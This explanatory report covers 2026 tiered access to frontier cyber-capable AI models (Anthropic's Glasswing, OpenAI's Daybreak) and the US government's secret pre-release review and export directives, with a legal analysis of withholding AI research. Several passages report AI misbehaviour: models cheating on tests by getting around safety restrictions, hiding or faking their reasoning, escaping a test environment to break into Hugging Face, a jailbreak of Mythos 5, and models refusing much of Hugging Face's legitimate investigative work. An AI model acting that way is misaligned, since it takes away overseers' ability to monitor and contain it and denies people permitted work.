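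The provider has to know who its users are, and users can lie about their identity. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but it says AI developers get around this through services that resell access from networks of fraudulent accounts. The developers then use Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. When Anthropic released a new model during one such campaign, by the Chinese company MiniMax, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic is the only source for these details and has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. If its account is right, developers can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights stay secure.

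### Project Glasswing

Tiered access gives vetted users abilities that the public does not get. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic limited access because it expected others to have such models before long and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first.

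Anthropic chose the participants. The twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, were large US organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

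In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic kept these names private too, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among them.

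Anthropic published technical details of some flaws after they were fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had exactly that text in April. This method lets a company prove later that it was telling the truth without helping attackers now.

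Public records of software flaws provide a check independent of Anthropic's own claims. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses them to compare the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

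Mosk found no sign that publishing more flaws helped attackers. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, because the partners disclosed more flaws while the number exploited did not change. There is no evidence yet that attackers succeeded less often.

Mosk acknowledges the comparison's weaknesses. Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, and a fix protects nobody until users install it. Even so, the comparison is much better evidence than OpenAI ever had about GPT-2.

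Anthropic then widened access in several steps. In June it released Fable 5, a public version of its next Mythos model. Fable 5 blocks security work that an attacker could also use. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model their own instructions, because the company thinks those carry the greatest risk.

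Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers that security professionals have been able to apply for since October. Glasswing's members moved to the highest tier.

| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Two days |
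| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Building attacks and testing systems with permission | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing power grids and systems that move money between banks | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

### Daybreak

OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May 2026. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* names eight launch partners, all technology or security companies, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Oracle. By August the partner programme listed 16 companies, among them consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG.

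Daybreak uses the levels of access that OpenAI described a few days before the launch in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The levels differ mainly in what the model refuses to do. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a working attack on a publicly known flaw. GPT-5.5 refuses by default, but for a vetted user it writes the attack for a test environment. It will not aim the attack at a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, also prepares the live attack.

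OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The public model therefore already had most of the same abilities, and OpenAI relied on the model's refusals and on checks of who was asking to prevent misuse. Someone who steals a vetted user's account gets past both, so OpenAI requires stronger login security at higher access levels.

Most organisations are meant to benefit indirectly, through partners that build the models into security products or use them on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access to the model stays with the partner. Companies apply to become partners, and OpenAI contacts those whose plans it considers a good fit. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* says that applying guarantees neither a place nor access to a model.

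OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups that could not otherwise afford it, such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives early results from 65 open-source projects: 1,885 findings and 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458, or roughly one for every four findings. Anthropic reports the same difficulty, that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

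### What outside researchers objected to

In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they wanted far more information. They complained that Anthropic had shown a "highlight reel" without saying how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist. A model that raises thousands of false alarms still requires many skilled people to sort through them. They added that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models.

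Later evidence answered part of this. Anthropic reported that independent security firms, and in a few cases its own staff, had checked 1,752 of the findings in open-source software that Mythos rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. Mosk also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, in which Mythos Preview performed much better than the strongest public models. On one US test of building working attacks, it scored 57.2, while the best public model from OpenAI scored 40.7.

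The complaint about who got access has held up better. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos to be weakest on unusual software, such as that in medical devices and industrial machinery, because its training data included little of it. An attacker who knows those systems could make up for that weakness. They argued that about 50 companies could not replace the whole research community's knowledge, and they called for independent audits and funded access for academics. One reader replied that they had ignored the risk of wider access, since professors would share the model with their students.

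Independent researchers who sell the flaws they find to software companies had no access to Mythos at its launch. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there afterwards, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. These researchers kept working but gave more attention to software that Mythos had not reached.

Individuals can now join Anthropic's lowest tier but not the two above it, regardless of skill. Vetting is also harder for small firms. A security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one proof of standing, such as full membership of an international association of security teams. A small firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, publish information about its services and supply evidence of recent work.

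Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's first terms required the partners to keep their findings inside the programme, so for some weeks they could not warn others freely. Anthropic said the partners had wanted this, partly because they feared becoming targets. It relaxed the rule in May, amid pressure from legislators who worried about smaller organisations. Partners may now share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they leave time for repairs.

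*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse excluded applicants have. Anthropic's October rules cover the criteria in some detail but offer less on appeals. A rejected applicant may reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

Vetting did not keep everyone out, either. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, though they reportedly did not use it for hacking. In a statement quoted in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. Every organisation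 that receives a restricted model or helps to run it is another place it can leak from.

### Models that may never come out

Glasswing is based on the idea that a model is safe with the right users. In November 2026, Mills reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed this about their companies' strongest unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

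Her sources described two problems. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at cheating to get the reward, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or produce a misleading version of it.

Some employees want the companies to keep future frontier models internal and perhaps sell products based on them. Others want the companies to stop training new frontier models. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety.

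An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

In its reply, Anthropic identifies the main weakness of this method. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but does little if its own developer cannot control it. Unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Withholding a model also gives outsiders less information than any other method, so oversight of how the company uses it internally becomes more important.

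The report relies on anonymous sources, and worried people are probably more willing than others to talk to a journalist about danger. But neither company disputed in its reply that the problem exists.

### Safety or commercial secrecy

A company that withholds a model for safety may also benefit commercially. Rivals cannot copy the work, customers may take the secrecy as a sign that the model is powerful, and critics have less to examine. RUSI notes that these companies have been motivated by both publicity and real concern since GPT-2. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details. Because motives are mixed, it is more useful to ask whether a particular restriction makes sense on security grounds than to ask which motive is sincere.

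What a company withholds is one sign of whether security is its real motive. Instructions for an attack help criminals, while the size of a model mainly interests competitors. A paper showing that a company's model is less safe than a rival's may help neither group much if it omits how to exploit the weakness, so security is a poor explanation for blocking it.

A company's choice of who gets access is also evidence of its motives. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Google, which builds competing models, and a company that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to do that. But participants pay for the model once their credits run out, and large software companies are valuable customers. Giving access to people who bring in little money, such as academics and volunteer maintainers, would be stronger evidence that the motives are not purely commercial. *After the Award* (2026) covers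 ten schemes that support academic use of AI, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic, but credits for a public model do not help a researcher who needs a restricted one.

Outsiders can also check whether the danger was real. In April 2026, a sceptic commenting under Schneier and Lie's essay wrote that there was no evidence for Anthropic's claims because public records showed no surge in serious flaws. By June, the partners were disclosing flaws at more than four times their average monthly rate for 2025. The increase does not prove that withholding the model from the public was right, but it makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's claims were only marketing.

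Internal records would be even better evidence. If a company's staff wrote down the expected harm, the alternatives and the conditions for release before the company decided whether to withhold something, an inspector could compare that record with the public explanation. They could also look for cases in which the company withheld something even though doing so hurt its own interests.

Finally, outsiders can see whether a restriction ends once rivals catch up. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. If one of those models becomes freely available and Anthropic still limits Mythos Preview to vetted users, it will need a different reason for the restriction.

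## How the US government came to control access to frontier models in 2026

At the start of 2026, a US company could decide who used its newest model. By July, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had restricted a launch at the government's request. Officials then wrote rules for reviewing models before release but did not publish them. Congress had passed no law setting up such a system, so the administration relied on an executive order and older powers over exports.

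### The June executive order

Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had already given the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models for testing before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

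President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review with four steps:

1. Agencies run classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
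3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early.

Under the text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. News reports often describe them instead as a wait before public release.

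Developers take part voluntarily. Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement for new models. Because that wording covers only the section itself, it leaves the government's other powers unchanged, including its power to control exports. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 60 days.

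The tests measure only cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that helps people make a pathogen but is poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the order does not define a covered model, that major developers may decline to take part, and that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could give hackers a new target.

A separate part of the order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute repairs. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) describes the model review as a companion to Gold Eagle that identifies models powerful enough to need a government check.

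### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order and three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export-control directive. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

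Accounts of the danger differ. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, relayed reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and the White House worried that China might obtain the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. Anthropic wrote that the directive gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak was essentially a request to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, the model had found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the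 weeks before the launch.

Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had overreacted or knew something Anthropic did not. Anthropic wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis.

Access to the models returned in stages. According to a letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the government let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Other users regained access on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

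The terms of the settlement are less clear. Fortune (2026) quoted Lutnick as saying the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. "Alignment" could mean better protection against hackers, or something much broader. The senators asked which law allowed officials to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls, and how the officials recorded such demands.

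### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

On the day some partners regained Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of to the public. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and that officials had asked for a limited preview first. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and partners abroad. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly the next day.

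It was initially unclear who had chosen the 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

Records from a later lawsuit support the stronger version. The government had to describe each document it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny summarises the list. The list includes 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. Officials took the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Developers apparently submit their customer lists, and the government tells them which customers may have the model early.

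The earliest of these records dates from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, so officials were apparently clearing partners five weeks before they finished the review framework. The latest dates from 17 September, so the practice continued after the two June cases. The descriptions do not show whether officials ever rejected anyone.

Critics, including Adam Conner in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, call the result licensing under another name. His publisher, the Center for American Progress, is a progressive think tank that opposes much of what the administration does. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that the steps together work as one because the government sets the standards, clears the early users and approves the date of public release, and companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

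The order's denial of licensing power covers only one section of the order, and the June directive rested on a different power. On a close reading, the directive therefore does not contradict the denial, although Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The distinction still gives developers little protection, because a developer may lawfully decline the review, but the government could then use export controls to take its model off the market.

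The evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear is mostly about timing. Developers also have commercial reasons to cooperate. RUSI notes that a close relationship with US security agencies can bring contracts and an advantage over rivals. Cooperation spread to Google, which said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

### What is known about the framework

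Officials met their deadline with the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft.

On 4 August the White House held a meeting about its AI model evaluation framework. The leading laboratories attended, along with Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). But a source told Nolan, for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

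Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from Nolan's article. The framework reportedly applies only to models that are closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and present a risk to national security. Her source said officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it together. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail.

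One reported condition is that "employees would be limited" in their access to a model under review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, but it could also refer to government employees. If she is right, the framework covers internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, which most earlier proposals ignored. One published sentence could clarify the meaning for people who worry about what companies do with unreleased models.

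Reporters also revealed the exemption for open models, in Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). The exemption is odd for a security programme because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. A practical explanation is that a voluntary US scheme has no power over Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies whose open models come closest to American frontier models.

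The exemption could help or hurt open-model developers in the United States. They avoid a delay of a month or more, which helps them catch up. But some told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

The framework's legal status also appears to have changed. The order makes the tests classified but does not say whether the framework is. In August a White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Yet by the end of October the government was relying partly on the exemption for classified information. Officials may have classified the framework in the meantime, or it may have contained classified details from the start.

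### The campaign to publish it

The five senators sent their letter to six senior officials on 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their nine questions covered the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority, the officials responsible, the role of outside experts and affected companies' right to present evidence and appeal. They also wanted Congress to replace the arrangement with a public framework set out in law.

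On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president, asking the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories, who rarely agree about regulation, included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own law without having seen the framework.

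Protect Democracy took the legal route. It requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The case has gone badly for it so far:

- **Mid-September:** the government released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, found almost everything blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), he reported learning little beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.
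- **15 September:** Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things: the framework, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.
- **30 October:** the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that no part was separable from the rest. Its list showed no terms for joining Gold Eagle.

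The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing by 6 November.

Gold reported that two Democratic senators asked in October how much industry had influenced the framework. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told reporters that oversight should not be placed inside the security agencies, where few people can question it. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the administration had published the framework or that a court had ordered it to.

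### Which parts need to be secret

The government's October letter cites legal exemptions and gives very little reasoning, but there is a reasonable case for secrecy. If the threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it and avoid review. A foreign government could also learn which abilities US agencies fear and how well the agencies can measure them. A public list of trusted partners would show attackers where to look for the strongest models, a risk that had also worried Anthropic's Glasswing partners.

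Officials may also need to move faster than a public process allows. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The senators who complained about secrecy cited this as proof that the government could not be passive.

The risk of evasion is a weaker reason to keep the threshold secret than it seems. Only developers can tune a model to stay under the threshold, and the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers. Keeping it from everyone else does nothing to stop them. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that wants to avoid review can also decline to take part, so it gains little by manipulating its scores. Evasion is a serious worry only if developers cannot really refuse, and the administration says they can.

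The worry about foreign governments holds up better, but it applies to the tests and the threshold, not to deadlines or appeals.

The need to act quickly can justify acting before explaining, and it may excuse a brief letter on a Friday evening if officials believed that hackers were about to misuse a model. But it does not explain why a document that took two months to write, about a review that lasts up to 30 days, was still secret four months after it was finished.

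The case for secrecy therefore varies a good deal from one part of the system to another.

| Part of the system | Case for secrecy | What the government could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and attack methods | Strong, since attackers could copy the methods and developers could train models on the questions | The kinds of ability that the tests cover |
| The exact threshold | Moderate, since it shows adversaries what US agencies fear and can measure | A general description of a covered model, and whether open models count |
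| A jailbreak that leads to a restriction | Strong until the developer repairs it, weak afterwards | How serious it was, and whether other models had the same weakness |
| Names of trusted partners | Moderate, since attackers could target them and customer lists are commercially sensitive | How many there are, of what kind, and how others can apply |
| Legal authority | Weak, although lawyers' advice to the president may stay private | The statute or other power that officials rely on |
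| Who decides, by when, and how to appeal | Very weak | All of it |

The government pointed to a draft executive order of 24 May as its legal authority and withheld the draft as privileged. Withholding it may be fair, but the government can name the power it is using without disclosing its lawyers' discussions.

The lack of an appeal process probably does the most direct harm. A company can't show that officials misapplied a criterion it has never seen. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, which it could do because it is large and had staff who already dealt with the government, but customers who lost access had nobody to negotiate with.

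The coalition's warning about large companies is plausible, though the evidence so far is about access to information, not market share. Three leading developers saw a draft and could comment on it. A small company whose models are far from the frontier loses little by not knowing the threshold, but it loses more as a customer if a larger competitor is on a list of trusted partners and gets the best models weeks earlier.

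Political favouritism is the hardest risk to assess, because secrecy would hide it. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines the president blocking one company's model to help another company in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it acknowledges that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

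The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The finding that officials had used a security label to punish the company makes it harder to accept security claims on trust. The ruling does not show that the Commerce Department's June directive, a separate decision, was also retaliation.

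### Securitisation and other countries

RUSI uses "securitisation", a term from security studies, to mean recasting an issue as an existential threat urgent enough to justify exceptional measures. A smaller group then makes the decisions, without the usual debate, disclosure and oversight.

RUSI's analysts applied the term to frontier AI in June, before the framework existed, and later events fit it well. An intelligence chief decides which models count, officials clear customers by email, and legislators have to ask what the rules are. The term describes how people make decisions about a threat, which may still be real. RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve some attention from security agencies, but it worries that a few people decide who may use the models, on terms nobody else can see.

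RUSI also warns that companies may lose their independence, with the government shaping what they offer. Without shared standards, each developer bargains with the government alone, and a company that officials have just labelled a security risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. The private meetings that allow this could at the same time let big companies shape the government's rules, as the coalition feared.

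On 12 June, users in allied countries lost access to two of the most capable models. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France a few days later, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive.

RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards models they control. It points to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty, a British consortium that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and regional projects such as Latin America's Latam-GPT. These plans are weak evidence of the directive's effect, because governments and companies must have begun work on them earlier; Latam-GPT was announced in February. But the directive did give their supporters a good example of what they feared.

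Chinese developers may benefit most, because no foreign government can switch off an open model that users have already downloaded. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The five senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive more customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. That rise may have had other causes. The senators also pointed out that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in, because US frontier models refused much of the work. Those refusals were built into the models, and the senators blamed them partly on companies overcorrecting under government pressure.

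A government can inspect advanced models without keeping the rules secret. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the AI Office can demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. RUSI calls the contrast with the US order "arguably the heart of the matter". Both governments claim a right to inspect private companies' models, but anyone can read the European law, while the US review depends on a classified threshold and a framework that only selected companies have seen.

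The European approach has problems of its own. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator. The EU's published code of practice requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but does not define it. The EU's powers could not have helped Europeans who lost access to Fable 5 in June, because officials can inspect a model but cannot make a US company supply it against the US government's orders.

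## Whether the law allows AI research to be kept from publication

The June 2026 directive against Anthropic stopped people from using two models but did not stop anyone from publishing a paper. Lawfully blocking publication would be much harder in the United States. No statute gives the government a general power to classify private AI research, and the First Amendment makes courts suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it is published.

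### The tools that already exist

Four kinds of legal restriction can reach some research.

| Tool | Who decides | Who can review the decision | Does it reach private researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials authorised by the president | A panel from several agencies, and courts, which usually defer | Mostly through government contracts and clearances |
| Restricted data on nuclear weapons and materials | Congress wrote the definition, and the Department of Energy decides what to release from it | Courts, if the government prosecutes or asks for an injunction | Yes, even if they never dealt with the government |
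| Secrecy orders on patents | The patent office, when a defence or security agency asks | The Secretary of Commerce, while courts can award compensation | Yes, if they apply for a patent |
| Export controls | Mainly the Department of Commerce | The department itself, and courts on constitutional claims | Yes, with an exemption for fundamental research |

Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it, so they cannot classify a paper by a professor who has no government contract. They can classify the results of the government's own tests of a company's model, and a company that joins those tests may have to accept secrecy terms.

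Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on making or using atomic weapons is "restricted data", which is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if no official has labeled it. This doctrine is known as "born secret". A physicist working alone at home could therefore write something she may not lawfully publish. AI research is not restricted data unless it deals with nuclear weapons or materials.

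A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application. It lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Agencies have used hundreds of these orders on cryptography. A researcher who publishes without seeking a patent isn't subject to them.

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer explains a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California, the law may treat the conversation as an export. An exemption for fundamental research keeps this rule from halting work at universities. It covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. Information that is already public is also exempt.

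The exemption protects a laboratory that intends to publish, but a company that keeps its methods secret may lose the exemption. The Commerce Department followed the same logic in January 2025, when it issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not of weights that anyone could download. The next administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

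### The First Amendment analysis

Congress could write a broader law, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether courts would uphold it. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. Mark and Scher both consider classifying research a sound policy, so their doubts about its legality carry some weight.

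Mark and Scher first consider what counts as speech. Engineers write training algorithms in readable text, discuss them with each other and teach them in graduate courses. Courts would therefore probably protect these algorithms as speech, although those in a company's research might get less protection than those in a university's. Nobody reads a model's billions or trillions of weights individually. Mark and Scher compare the weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, and conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect them.

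The conclusion about weights is less certain than the one about algorithms. In the Bernstein case, a federal appeals court left open whether object code is protected, because the program before it was in source code, the form that people write and read. Mark and Scher mistakenly write that the court refused to protect object code. Other courts have held that code can be both expressive and functional, and that the government may regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses.

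A "classified" label restrains a newspaper or journal only when the government enforces it. The government tried to do so in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, and the Supreme Court refused. Mark and Scher draw on that case for their test, under which the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The phrase comes from one justice's separate opinion, but later courts have relied on it.

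Few AI papers would meet such a test. A paper that shows how to train a model with a third of the usual computing power could lead to harm only after somebody applied the method, trained a dangerous model, and misused it or lost control of it. A working attack on an unrepaired flaw in hospital software would be more likely to meet the test, since criminals could use it the same day. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the government more evidence about what models do, but a judge would still ask what a particular paper adds.

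Limits on releasing a model or giving people access to it are easier to defend. A law that requires approval first is an administrative prior restraint, like a permit for a march. Courts accept such schemes if they include four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing approval
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The legal standard then depends largely on whether the rule targets content. A test of whether a model resists being shut down concerns conduct, so the government would need to show only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. A ban on models that give instructions for a biological weapon concerns content, so the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes meet that standard, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let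 it forbid training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

If a court ever treated the voluntary federal framework as a licensing scheme, its unpublished standards would count against it.

Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the authority to classify private AI research or require approval for frontier models in general. The Supreme Court now expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers.

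They also want Congress to free an AI regulator from many of the usual procedures. White House review of a major rule can take up to 90 days before public comment and another 90 afterwards. The steps they list for approving a new form to collect information from companies take about nine months in total, by which time the models have changed. They accept that slow procedures can protect the public from hasty rules, but think hasty AI development is the greater threat.

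Affected people would lose the stage at which they can object and the agency has to answer them. Agencies already have a less drastic option. In an emergency, they can issue an interim rule that takes effect immediately and accept comments afterwards.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A federal court has directly considered the "born secret" doctrine only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government said the article contained restricted data and sued.

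In March the district judge, Robert Warren, stopped publication. He thought the article might help another country build a bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He suggested that a panel of experts mediate, but the magazine declined.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case before the appeals court could rule, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

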